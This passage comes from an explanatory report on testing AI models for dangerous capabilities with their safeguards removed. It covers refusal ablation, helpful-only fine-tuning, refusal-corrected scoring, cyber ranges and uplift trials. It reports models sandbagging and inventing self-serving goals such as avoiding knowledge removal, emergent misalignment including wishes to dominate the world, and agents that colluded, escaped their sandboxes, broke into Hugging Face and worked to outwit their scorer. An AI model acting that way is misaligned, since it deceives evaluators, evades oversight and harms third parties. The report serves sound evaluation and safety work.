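| Llama 3.1 405B | Original | 3% | 85% | 0.03 | 97% |
| | Fine-tuned | 80% | 85% | 0.68 | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Original | 21% | 84% | 0.18 | 97% |
| | Fine-tuned | 92% | 84% | 0.77 | 89% |
| | Refusal-edited | 98% | 84% | 0.82 | 97% |

As in Bowen and colleagues' earlier work on Llama 3, accuracy hardly moved when the refusals went.

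Dombrowski and colleagues multiply compliance by accuracy to estimate what they call effective dangerous capabilities. The product is near zero for a model that knows a lot but always refuses, and low for one that always complies but knows little. The "safety gap" is the product after removing the safeguards minus the product before. For the fine-tuned Llama models, the gap is about 0.32 at 1 billion parameters, 0.53 at 8 billion, 0.49 at 70 billion and 0.65 at 405 billion. Overall, it widens with scale, as they conclude. It dips at 70 billion mostly because the original model already complied with 18% of the requests.

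A low score on the combined measure, the product of accuracy and compliance, can mean either that the model lacks knowledge or that the removal of its safeguards half failed. The refusal-edited 8B model scores 0.73 and the fine-tuned 405B model 0.68. The larger model clearly has more knowledge, and it scores lower only because the removal worked less well. Readers can't tell the two causes apart from the product alone, so it's better to publish both factors. The two factors also come from different questions, with accuracy measured on harmless-looking ones and compliance on openly dangerous ones. As Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge, the product will be too high if models are less accurate on the dangerous questions.

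The quality ratings show damage that the multiple-choice test did not detect. Fine-tuning typically made answers to the trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, though larger models lost less. Among the Llama models, the drop ranged from 5 points at 405 billion parameters to 23 points at 8 billion. The fine-tuned 8B model lost no points on the biology test, so a tester who checked only multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that fine-tuning had not harmed it. Experts who then asked it for long written answers would have been judging a worse model than the one Meta released.

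Refusal ablation did much better, with every edited Llama model scoring within 2 points of its original on trivia. But the software found no usable direction in the smallest Qwen model, and the team never produced a good edited version of the 405B Llama. A researcher who commented on *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* reported that, in a week of informal experiments, edited models kept their original inclinations but still sometimes refused, and that full compliance tended to require fine-tuning.

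These results don't show that training for compliance has to damage a model. The fine-tuning used few resources by design. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, a summary for a wider audience, that their small data sets may not fully reveal a model's helpfulness or its dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's compliant version of gpt-oss kept its general scores, so a developer with similar resources can probably avoid most of the loss, but it should still measure it.

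### Tasks that need tools

Changing a model in a way that barely affects its short answers can still make it fail long tasks. Trivia questions take one step, but many dangerous-capability tests give the model tools and let it work through dozens of steps.

David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, compared four official open-weight models with less restricted derivatives that other people had published. Working in an isolated environment, each version made five attempts at each of 30 small security tasks, such as finding a planted flaw in some code or checking that a patch fixed it. This gave 150 runs per version.

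Google's official Gemma 4 31B succeeded in 0.7% of its runs and the less restricted derivative in 14.0%. The official model never refused in any of those runs, so refusals don't explain the gap. David and Gervais also gave both versions ordinary coding problems unrelated to security, and the derivative was much better at those too. The gap is therefore not good evidence that refusal training had been suppressing the official model's hacking ability.

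With Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, the official model did better, succeeding in 5 runs while the refusal-edited derivative succeeded in none. Problems using the tools accounted for 124 of the derivative's 150 runs, compared with 35 for the official model. When Dombrowski and colleagues edited the same base model, it lost only 1 point on trivia. The two edited versions came from different makers, so the damage might be specific to one of them. Still, a tester who checked an edited model on trivia alone could miss a fault that makes it useless as an agent.

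The success rates are too low to support fine comparisons, since the best version succeeded in 21 of 150 runs. David and Gervais also stress that the derivatives may differ from the originals in more than their refusals, a problem their harmless coding tasks exposed. A tester who downloads a ready-made "uncensored" model faces the same problem.

### Side effects in existing helpful-only models

Removing refusals can change a model's behavior as well as its skill. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* looked for such changes in five existing models: the 32-billion-parameter version of Zhao and Dong's Jinx, Anthropic's helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and a refusal-edited Qwen3.5.

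Some of the problems would make a model look less capable than it is. The helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often refused requests from StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful prompts, and Opus 4.5 refused some of them too. When a user questioned Jinx or Sonnet 4.5 after a harmful reply, the model often expressed regret and called the reply inappropriate. This doesn't matter in a single exchange, because the tester already has the answer, but it could matter a great deal in a long task, where a model that starts objecting partway through may not finish.

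The Qwen-based models show that a model can stop refusing without giving proper answers. Their original developer trained them to avoid subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. With reasoning turned on, the original Qwen3.5 either refused questions on these subjects or answered in the party's framing 93.5% of the time. The refusal-edited version never refused, but 96.5% of its answers used the party's framing. If a model gives similarly slanted answers about virology, a grader who only looks for the words "I can't help" will record full compliance and miss that the content is poor.

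The researchers tested for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by giving models simple arithmetic problems along with information suggesting that a high score would interfere with a goal set in the system prompt. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 sandbagged much more often than the ordinary version. The ordinary model often recognized the setup as a test and rejected it, while the helpful-only one reasoned explicitly that its assigned goal came before accuracy. The other four helpful-only models sandbagged about as much as their ordinary counterparts or less.

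This looks partly like excessive obedience, because the model was pursuing a goal that someone had given it. A capability test wouldn't normally include such a goal, so the result is less alarming than sandbagging without any goal would be. Still, testers should read their own system prompts carefully for anything that a very literal model could take as a reason to do badly.

Most of the models, including Jinx, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and the edited Qwen, also supported users who expressed delusions. They had apparently learned to stop objecting in general. That could distort any test in which people work with the model, because users can waste days on a bad plan if the model never challenges it. Anthropic may have seen this with Claude Mythos 5.1. Its red teamers found that the model gave optimistic plans and dismissed real obstacles until challenged. Anthropic notes that such flaws may be more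 pronounced in the helpful-only variant the red teamers used.

Other side effects make these models poor subjects for studying propensity. Jinx often gave egregiously misaligned answers to a set of eight ordinary questions. It recommended dangerous or criminal actions, wrote that it wanted to dominate the world, and occasionally invented system instructions to "ignore human laws and values". Researchers call this emergent misalignment, in which narrow training produces bad behavior in unrelated situations. The helpful-only Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers much more rarely, and these usually expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better.

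Some models are affected much more than others. Wang and colleagues put 44 questions designed to bring out malicious answers to OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o, which had a misalignment score of 7%. The bad answers came from a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and showed no general pattern of malice. This may be because the model never had safety training to undo, but the questions and grading also differed from those used for Jinx. The developers of most helpful-only models haven't published their training methods, so outsiders can't tell what caused the differences.

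Most of the models were also hard to steer. They followed other system prompts but kept helping with harmful requests even when the system prompt explicitly told them to refuse. A truly helpful-only assistant would follow that instruction like any other, whereas these models behave more as if their ability to refuse were broken.

### What character training fixed and what it made worse

To find out whether the training method caused the faults in existing helpful-only models, the researchers made their own helpful-only versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. They started with a simple method, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train the models to comply with harmful prompts, and adding math problems to maintain general ability. The resulting models had many of the same faults, including misalignment that generally increased during training.

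As a control, they repeated the fine-tuning with the same amount of harmless data in place of the compliance examples. Those models still rarely complied with harmful requests and showed no egregious misalignment, so the faults came from learning to comply, not from fine-tuning itself. However, Dombrowski and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B complied with 86% of dangerous biology requests after training on 1,000 harmless examples, many of them refusals. The models and data differ, so both findings can be right, but developers shouldn't assume they know how harmless training will affect a particular model's refusals.

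The researchers then wrote a constitution describing how a helpful-only assistant behaves and used it in two more recipes. One added conversations in which the model answered questions about its character and another model judged the answers against the constitution. The other added both these conversations and synthetic documents, which are texts generated based on the constitution. The table compares the three recipes.

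| Behavior | Compliance training only | With character questions | With character questions and documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful prompts | High | High | High |
| Misalignment | Some | Less | Less |
| Regret after complying | Very common | Less common | Very rare |
| Helping when the system prompt says to refuse | Common | Less common | Less common |
| Validating delusions | Common | Still common | Still common |
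| Sandbagging | Lower | Lower | Significantly higher |

Character training fixed much of what was wrong. The researchers also checked whether it had only hidden the misalignment until something triggered it, by putting the models through a harmful exchange and then asking them about seeking power. The models trained on documents became slightly more misaligned, but remained far less misaligned than the other helpful-only models. The new character was still incomplete. The version of Haiku trained on documents often described itself as harmless when asked whether it had been trained to be harmless or only helpful.

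The researchers also looked for signs that a compliant model might be suppressing reluctance. In one of the Qwen models, they identified patterns of internal activity associated with different emotions and compared those patterns on pairs of requests, one innocent and the other made harmful by an added sentence. The harmful requests produced more activity linked to guilt and desperation than the innocent ones, but this activity was generally weaker than the activity linked to positive states such as calm. The internal activity roughly matched the calm tone of the answers, which is mild evidence against hidden distress.

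The increase in sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities, is the most worrying result for capability testing. Models trained on the synthetic documents sandbagged significantly more than the ordinary models or the other helpful-only versions. They sometimes did so without being given a goal, inventing one in their reasoning, such as getting deployed or avoiding the removal of some of their knowledge. These models also had the most consistent character. A developer that needs a model for measuring capability would do better to stop at the character questions, unless the version trained on documents passes a sandbagging test. For research where a stable character matters more than a maximal score, the version trained on documents might be the better choice.

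Nobody yet knows how well these findings carry over to frontier models, because Haiku 4.5 and the Qwen models are small by current standards. All of the trained models showed more misalignment and other problems when they answered without reasoning first, so testers should run their checks in the same reasoning mode they'll use for the capability test.

### Four checks before relying on the model

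Before using a helpful-only model, testers should check how often it complies, whether it matches the released model on harmless tasks, whether it deliberately underperforms, and how close the checkpoint (saved copy) it was made from is to the final one. A failed check weakens reassuring results most, because a damaged or reluctant model may fail at a dangerous task that the released model could do.

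The compliance rate should be measured on requests that match the actual test in subject and format. A model that answers 100 out of 100 requests could still refuse about 3% of the time. That is negligible for single questions but not for long tasks. If a model had an independent 1% chance of refusing at each step, it would get through only 37% of 100-step tasks without refusing. Graders should also read some of the answers to check their substance, and ask follow-up questions to see whether the model retracts them.

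If the model fails this check, testers can't treat its score as a measure of ability in the subjects where it refuses. A refusal-corrected score, which leaves out the refused questions, helps when refusals are few and scattered. It helps much less when the model refuses the most dangerous questions, because the remaining questions are probably the easier ones.

To check that the two versions perform equally well on harmless tasks, testers need to run both on work that neither refuses and that resembles the real test. For a test with tools, that means ordinary coding or laboratory-planning tasks with the same tools. Testers also need enough tasks to detect a small difference. With 100 questions, a comparison between two models that each get about 85% right is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. Narrowing that to 3 points takes roughly 1,100 questions for each model, or fewer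 if testers compare the answers question by question.

A helpful-only model that does worse than the released model on harmless tasks probably does worse on dangerous ones too, so a low score on dangerous tasks doesn't show that the released model is incapable of them. Adding the missing points back isn't a reliable correction, because a loss of 10 points on trivia might correspond to a much larger loss on a long task. If the helpful-only model does better on harmless tasks, as the Gemma derivative did, its score on dangerous tasks may overstate what someone could get from the product by jailbreaking it.

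Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos 5 shows why the comparison matters. The company used an earlier helpful-only version for several biology tests and states that it never directly compared that version's performance with the final model's, though it expected them to be broadly similar. On one long virology task, the helpful-only version scored 0.77, just under the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable and lower than two earlier models. Anthropic traced the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps that earned points. Those shorter answers could be typical of Mythos 5 or a result of the helpful-only training, and putting a few hundred harmless questions to both versions might have shown which. The answer mattered little in this case because Anthropic considered the difference unimportant and kept its safeguards in place anyway.

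Testers can check for sandbagging by running the arithmetic test with and without a goal in the system prompt, and by reading transcripts from the capability test. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had a model grade 500 randomly chosen transcripts of the helpful-only version taking automated biology tests. None scored above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging or considering it. One scored above 2 for strange behavior, because the model garbled a tool request and then produced gibberish. This is reasonable evidence that the model wasn't openly planning to fail. However, the audit would not catch a model that deliberately did slightly worse without writing down why, and Anthropic calls the audit lightweight.

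A failed sandbagging test is the hardest of these failures to repair. Testers can see and count refusals, but a deliberately wrong answer looks just like an honest mistake. Until the developer retrains the model or finds what triggers the behavior, testers can't infer anything about the model's ability from low scores, though high scores are still evidence of what it can do.

The helpful-only model should come from a checkpoint close to the released version. Wallace and colleagues started from a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss with similar abilities, and warn that their figures aren't exactly comparable with those in the model card, which describes the released version. Anthropic calls its earlier snapshot of Mythos 5.1 "representative". Testers can check such a claim by giving both models dangerous-capability tests that the ordinary model doesn't refuse. Anthropic ran its biological sequence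 design tests on the final Mythos 5.1 because refusals weren't a problem there. Running the same tests on the helpful-only snapshot would show how much the two models differ in biology, not just on harmless tasks.

If the snapshot is well behind, the results describe an older and probably weaker model. The developer can repeat the most important tests on a newer helpful-only version or require a wider margin below its capability threshold. If the score is already close to the threshold, the developer needs to repeat the tests.

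Testers who train a helpful-only model further to see how dangerous it could become have to repeat the checks on the resulting model. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward models for giving wrong advice or insecure code, the helpful-only o3-mini became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. A faulty grader that accidentally rewards bad answers could have a similar effect, so a model that passed every check before the further training might fail them afterward.

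## Measuring dangerous capabilities with safeguards off

To measure a dangerous capability, testers first choose a route to harm, such as obtaining and growing a known virus, and pick out the steps an attacker would find hardest. They write tasks based on those steps, give the model the tools an attacker would have, and run every task several times because a model's answers vary. They grade the results with an answer key or a rubric. A score is hard to interpret by itself, so they compare it with the scores of human experts or with a limit the developer set in advance.

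SecureBio's ABC-Bench is a typical example. Its three tasks are to design DNA fragments that join into a viral sequence, get such fragments past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, and program a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. SecureBio gives each model a command line, Python and specialist tools such as a robot simulator, runs each task ten times, and compares the results with human experts' results.

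A test like this can mislead even when the model cooperates fully. Anthropic plans to drop a similar SecureBio test of evading DNA screening because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the designs would work biologically. The automatic grader can reject valid approaches and pass designs that would never produce a working virus. Small software changes can also shift scores. When Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about practical laboratory work, Claude Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, so a gap of 0.03 or 0.04 between two models is weak evidence that one is more capable. Refusals can distort a score by far more than that.

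### GPT-5.5 with its biology filter off

SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026. This was a classifiers-off configuration, in which the API's biological content filter was off throughout but the checkpoints still had their refusal training. SecureBio gave the newer checkpoint four sets of questions at very high reasoning effort.

| Question set | Subject | Score | Refused |
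|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting practical virology | 52.0% | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Standard laboratory methods | 56.2% | None |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work on viruses of especially high concern | 64.7% | 0.1% |
| World Class Biology | Advanced knowledge that few experts have | 53.2% | 4.9% |

The checkpoint outscored every human expert on all four sets, except one person who had answered only two of the World Class Biology questions. It almost never refused, so a helpful-only version would have had very few extra questions to answer, and these scores are good evidence of what the checkpoint knew.

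Results differed on the agent tasks. On ABC-Bench, the checkpoint partly or completely refused 23% of its attempts at the screening task. It refused far more often on ABLE, a set of nine tasks in which a model uses specialized biological AI tools to redesign a protein for a dual-use purpose, meaning one with both legitimate and harmful applications. SecureBio ran each task at least 20 times. The checkpoint refused at high rates on most of the nine tasks, and every run of the planning task included a refusal.

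SecureBio reports that, after correction for refusals, the checkpoint did about as well as other frontier models, but that the few remaining runs made it hard to conclude much. If a model refuses 18 of 20 runs, one success in the other two gives a score of 50%, and two give 100%.

The wording of the tasks probably explains much of the contrast. The virology questions are about how to carry out or fix an experiment, and the set excludes overtly hazardous material. The ABLE prompts have an explicitly dual-use objective, and an agent can refuse at many more steps. Refusals do the most damage to the data on the tasks that most resemble an attacker's work.

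### Refusal-corrected scores

Suppose a model refuses a share *r* of the questions and answers a share *a* of the rest correctly. If refusals score zero, its raw score is (1 − *r*)*a*. The refusal-corrected score leaves out the refused questions, so it is *a*.

Testers usually want to know instead what the model would have scored if it had answered every question. That full-compliance score is (1 − *r*)*a* + *rb*, where *b* is the accuracy the model would have had on the questions it refused. Since *b* is unobserved and could be anything from 0 to 1, the score lies between (1 − *r*)*a* and (1 − *r*)*a* + *r*. The width of that range is *r*, regardless of *a*.

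| Share refused | Accuracy on answered questions | Raw score | Possible score with full compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 66.5% | 66.5–71.5% |
| 35% | 70% | 45.5% | 45.5–80.5% |
| 90% | 70% | 7% | 7–97% |

All three models have a refusal-corrected score of 70%, but that figure is nearly meaningless for the last one. Real models also have high refusal rates. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90%. They were also the only models to beat the GPT-5.5 checkpoint on refusal-corrected scores. Because Opus 4 answered less than a tenth of the questions, its lead is very weak evidence of which model knows more.

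Even moderate refusal rates can make a ranking of models unreliable. GPT-5.4 got 57.2% on the World Class Biology questions it answered and refused about 16%, so with full compliance it could have scored anywhere from 48% to 64%. The GPT-5.5 checkpoint's range falls inside that one whether or not its 53.2% score counts refusals as zeros, so either model could be the better one.

The refusal-corrected score equals the full-compliance score only if the model would have been as accurate on the questions it refused as on those it answered. The model might have done worse on the refused questions, because the most dangerous questions are often the most specialized and developers may have filtered the relevant texts out of the training data. But recognizing that a question is dangerous may take knowledge that also helps answer it. Some dangerous pathogens also have a very large published literature,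 which would make questions about them easier. Without more evidence, testers can't tell whether the corrected score is too high or too low.

Repeated runs can narrow the range. Suppose 35% of all responses are refusals, but only 10% of the questions are ones the model refuses every time. It answered the other 90% at least once, so testers can use those answers to estimate how it would have done when it refused. This shrinks the uncertainty from 35 points to roughly 10, plus some sampling error, provided that whether the model refuses in a given run is unrelated to whether it would have been right. To compare two models, testers can also score both on only the questions that both answered.

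The most direct remedy is to ask a helpful-only version the refused questions, which gives an estimate of *b*. That estimate is only as good as the helpful-only version, so the compliance and skill checks have to come first. The range also accounts only for refusals, so the model's true ability could be above the top of the range if the model deliberately underperforms or the testers use poor prompts.

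### Refusals that contain the answer

SecureBio found that refused tasks often still earned credit, contrary to the assumption in the calculations so far. On three of the ABLE tasks, the checkpoint's raw accuracy was higher than the share of runs it didn't refuse, which would be impossible if every refusal scored zero.

In these runs the checkpoint typically declined and then offered a safer alternative that also happened to meet the original request. When one task called for a protein design tool for a dual-use objective, the checkpoint declined to recommend one, listed several correct tools as general examples, and then singled out a correct one as suitable for harmless work. In other runs it said it was refusing but kept using its tools and completed some or all of the task. When it refused ABC-Bench's screening task, it usually still gave a partly correct answer.

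If refused runs earn an average score of *c*, the raw score becomes (1 − *r*)*a* + *rc*. SecureBio's correction discards *c* because it excludes every run with a refusal statement, whatever the model did next. Every run of the planning task contained a refusal, so the correction left no runs to score, even though the checkpoint had met many of the criteria.

When a model objects to a task but still solves part of it, a capability test should count that part toward the lower bound on what the model can do. In a test of safeguards, the same run is at least a partial failure, since a malicious user would ignore the objection and read the rest. Graders can serve both purposes by recording separately whether the model refused and how much of the task it completed, because a single "refused" label leaves out the partial work.

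### What 22 hours of conversation added

Three SecureBio experts, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, also spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversations with the two checkpoints. The models discussed concepts freely but usually withheld practical detail on dangerous subjects. SecureBio judges that this probably limits the help a novice would get, though experienced people might still benefit from high-level research advice. Presenting a request as benign was sometimes enough to weaken a refusal.

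Refusals limited this testing too. Two of the experts had trouble finding the limits of the models' knowledge because the models refused so many requests in the experts' specialties. The experts could therefore judge the models best in the subjects least relevant to biosecurity. In these less sensitive areas, the newer checkpoint was impressive. Given a set of samples and a research aim, it proposed experiments that largely matched an unpublished study. But it also misread a paper and defended its mistake until an expert pointed it out.

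SecureBio could not draw conclusions about refusals in the released product either. It tested refusals with BioTIER, 542 prompts that its experts had sorted into ones a model should refuse and ones it should answer. The GPT-5.5 checkpoint refused fewer of the harmful prompts than GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 had its safety classifiers on and the checkpoint didn't, so the difference could come from the classifiers, the refusal training or both. SecureBio also didn't systematically test jailbreaks, so it was uncertain whether a highly motivated user could get around the safeguards.

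The refusal rate can also change after a test. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), most models' results on the same prompts were stable between October 6 and November 5, 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. Testers who use a hosted model should therefore count refusals during the capability runs, because a rate measured at the model's launch, or by another team a month earlier, may no longer apply.

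### Zero Energy

Refusals caused no such trouble for the strongest models in the AI Security Institute's (AISI) December 2026 test of hacking ability. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes the test's cyber range, Zero Energy, a simulated company network for practicing attacks. The network's design had been through a security review and nobody had deliberately planted a way in, so a model had to find a weakness the designers hadn't intended.

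That makes the range much harder than the one it followed. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Without a planted route, failure is also harder to interpret, because the network might have no usable weakness. A single success shows that it has one, at least as AISI set it up.

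GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. Twelve successes in 12 runs are statistically consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but even that rate would be more than enough for an attacker who could spend $50 on each attempt.

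AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, but it is unclear from this description whether they kept their refusal training. This hardly matters to the capability result for the two Astra models, which succeeded in every run and so lost none to refusals. It matters more for Sol, because a refusal and a failed attack both score zero. However, OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests and Sol only 59%. Since Sol is normally less likely to refuse than Astra, lack of skill is a better explanation for its failures than refusals, although only the transcripts could confirm this.

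Thesis9 notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra an unintended foothold in the network. Its successful runs therefore show that it could get from that foothold to the goal, but they are weaker evidence that it could have broken in without one. No security team was watching the network, so Zero Energy also didn't measure whether a model could avoid being noticed for hours, as an intruder on a real network must.

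Another assessment suggests that GPT-6 Astra barely improved on Sol at evading detection. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, reports that Astra had an average success rate of 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 85% for Sol. On evading detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. The two models might therefore perform more similarly on a network with active defenders than they did on Zero Energy. Irregular saw no successful attacks against fully hardened targets, but still concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

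Because the safeguards were disabled, the test doesn't measure how hard it would be to get past them in the public product. OpenAI's 91.5% refusal rate doesn't measure this either, because it is an average over a fixed set of requests. An attacker can reword a request after each refusal, but also needs the model to keep complying through a long operation. A red team has to attack the product itself to find out how often such an attack would succeed.

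### Measuring what people can do with the model

Automated tests leave out the person using the model. Anthropic encountered this limitation in its simulated influence campaign, where a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test appears so easy that it can't distinguish between strong models, and partly because the campaign's targets were simulated people.

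A human uplift trial measures how much a model helps people with a task. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, describes an early trial at Anthropic. Participants had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Each group had 8 to 10 people, hired through two contracting companies, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The institute listed no comparable trial at the other six developers it covered.

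This design is valuable because it has a control group. If people with Claude write better plans than people with only the internet, and nothing else differs between the groups, Claude is the likely cause. With the safeguards removed, the result didn't depend on how well participants could get around refusals.

The weakness is that the groups are small. Suppose each has nine people and individual scores typically vary by 20 percentage points around the group's average. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups would then extend about 20 points either way. A trial of that size can detect a very large benefit but could easily miss a moderate one. It also measures the quality of a written plan, which may be a poor indicator of whether the participants could carry it out.

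In its 2026 exercises for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic instead tested whether a model could replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon. Five biologists with doctorates, working with experts in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered fungus. Two teams included a plant disease specialist and three didn't. The teams with a specialist scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and the best team without one beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

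Anthropic agrees with the organizer, Frontier Design Group, that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. That may be true, but every team had the model, so nobody can tell how large the gap between specialists and generalists would have been without it. The model may have closed the gap, or the task may never have needed much specialist knowledge. Seven of the nine participants considered the task impossible without the model, which supports Anthropic's reading, but people are not very good judges of what they could have done without a tool they have just used.

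Anthropic also had experts try to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. A 0 meant the model offered nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches, and a 4 meant its insights were comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. With so few raters, the result depends heavily on who they are and how well they use the model.

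The exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, in November 2026, was larger. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's findings from two scenarios with 16 participants each, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth elements. Thirteen participants in the first and 14 in the second thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Since 16 hours is two working days, this implies that the model made people about seven times faster. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the graders doubted that the plans would work.

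Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the threshold for novel weapons, but objects that Anthropic hasn't made clear what higher number would have crossed it. He also doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability when it comes. The criticism is fair, because an estimate of days saved has no obvious danger level, and without a control group it isn't a measurement. A trial with an unaided group and a limit set in advance would be slower and more expensive, but its result would be much harder to dismiss.

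### Testing several snapshots

Developers can begin testing before a model is finished. Anthropic generally evaluates several snapshots during training, then bases its judgment on both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. For Mythos 5.1, it used an earlier helpful-only snapshot for the biology tests where refusals would have lowered the scores, and the final model for the rest.

This is a sensible way to divide the work, but it makes the results harder to compare. An early helpful-only snapshot refuses less than the final model and has had less training. If it scores higher on a dangerous task, that is probably because it refuses less. If the scores are the same, the final model may have gained skill and lost the same number of points to refusals. Testers can separate the two effects by also testing an ordinary snapshot from the same stage of training as the helpful-only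 one. The gap between the two early snapshots reflects refusals and any side effects of removing them, and the gap between the early ordinary snapshot and the final model reflects further training.

Refusal rates should be reported for each snapshot too. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of using another Claude model to check 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of Opus 4.6 for refusals, deliberate errors and unhelpful answers. The transcripts came from four versions of the model: two partly trained snapshots, the final model and a helpful-only version. A pooled refusal rate can hide a serious problem in one version. If each version supplied 250 transcripts and only one version ever refused, a pooled rate of 5% would mean that this version refused 20% of the time.

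Testing many snapshots also makes a high score by chance more likely. If a developer tests four equally capable snapshots and each score has a typical random error of three points, the highest score will be about three points too high on average. Using the highest score is reasonable when the aim is to avoid underestimating danger, but it is misleading to compare that score with a single run of last year's model and treat the difference as progress.

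## Containing models tested without safeguards and interpreting what they do

Testers switch off safeguards to measure a model's skill, but those safeguards also restrict what the model can do on its own initiative. For example, a classifier can block an attack on a company network whether a user or the model started it. With the classifier off, a skilled model is kept away from real computers mainly by the test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI's environment failed to contain models taking a hacking test, and they broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

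### From a hacking test to Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require the model to exploit a particular software weakness to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. In its technical report on the incident (August 2026), OpenAI says it ran ExploitGym without its production classifiers to estimate the models' maximum ability. The agents, copies of a model working independently with tools, ran in sandboxes, isolated environments with no direct internet access. But they all installed software from the same internal package server, which could fetch files from the internet.

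Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its cyber classifiers off. Neither was a helpful-only model, so the misalignment that training for compliance can cause doesn't explain the agents' behavior.

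Many of the tasks had no legitimate solution. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave one another messages on the package server. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
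|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Left messages on the package server during training, then reached the internet through it | An internal team saw some of the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator access to the server during an ExploitGym run | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders discovered the break-in, rebuilt the server and resumed cyber tests |
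| July 8–10 | Reached the internet again, started a new message board and found exposed Hugging Face credentials | No response |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | No response |
| July 19–21 | Broke into part of OpenAI's own infrastructure | An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to make the connection with Hugging Face on July 20 and disclose it on July 21 |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, along with credentials and some internal data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days and had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realized its own models were responsible.

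Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the events of May and June as missed warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The June alert is the most instructive because the monitoring worked. Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and a way into the network, yet the run continued. After the July outage, OpenAI fixed the weakness the agents had used and removed a shared password. But the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know how significant the messages were, and cyber tests resumed within two days of the alert. The agents then found another weakness in the same server.

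### Why the agents did it

OpenAI describes the agents as cheating by looking for solutions online, but METR found that they had already worked out how to compute the flags without solving the tasks. They believed, however, that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, about 60% mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. These figures are rough because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, did most of the reading, and the investigators didn't have time to check its classifications closely.

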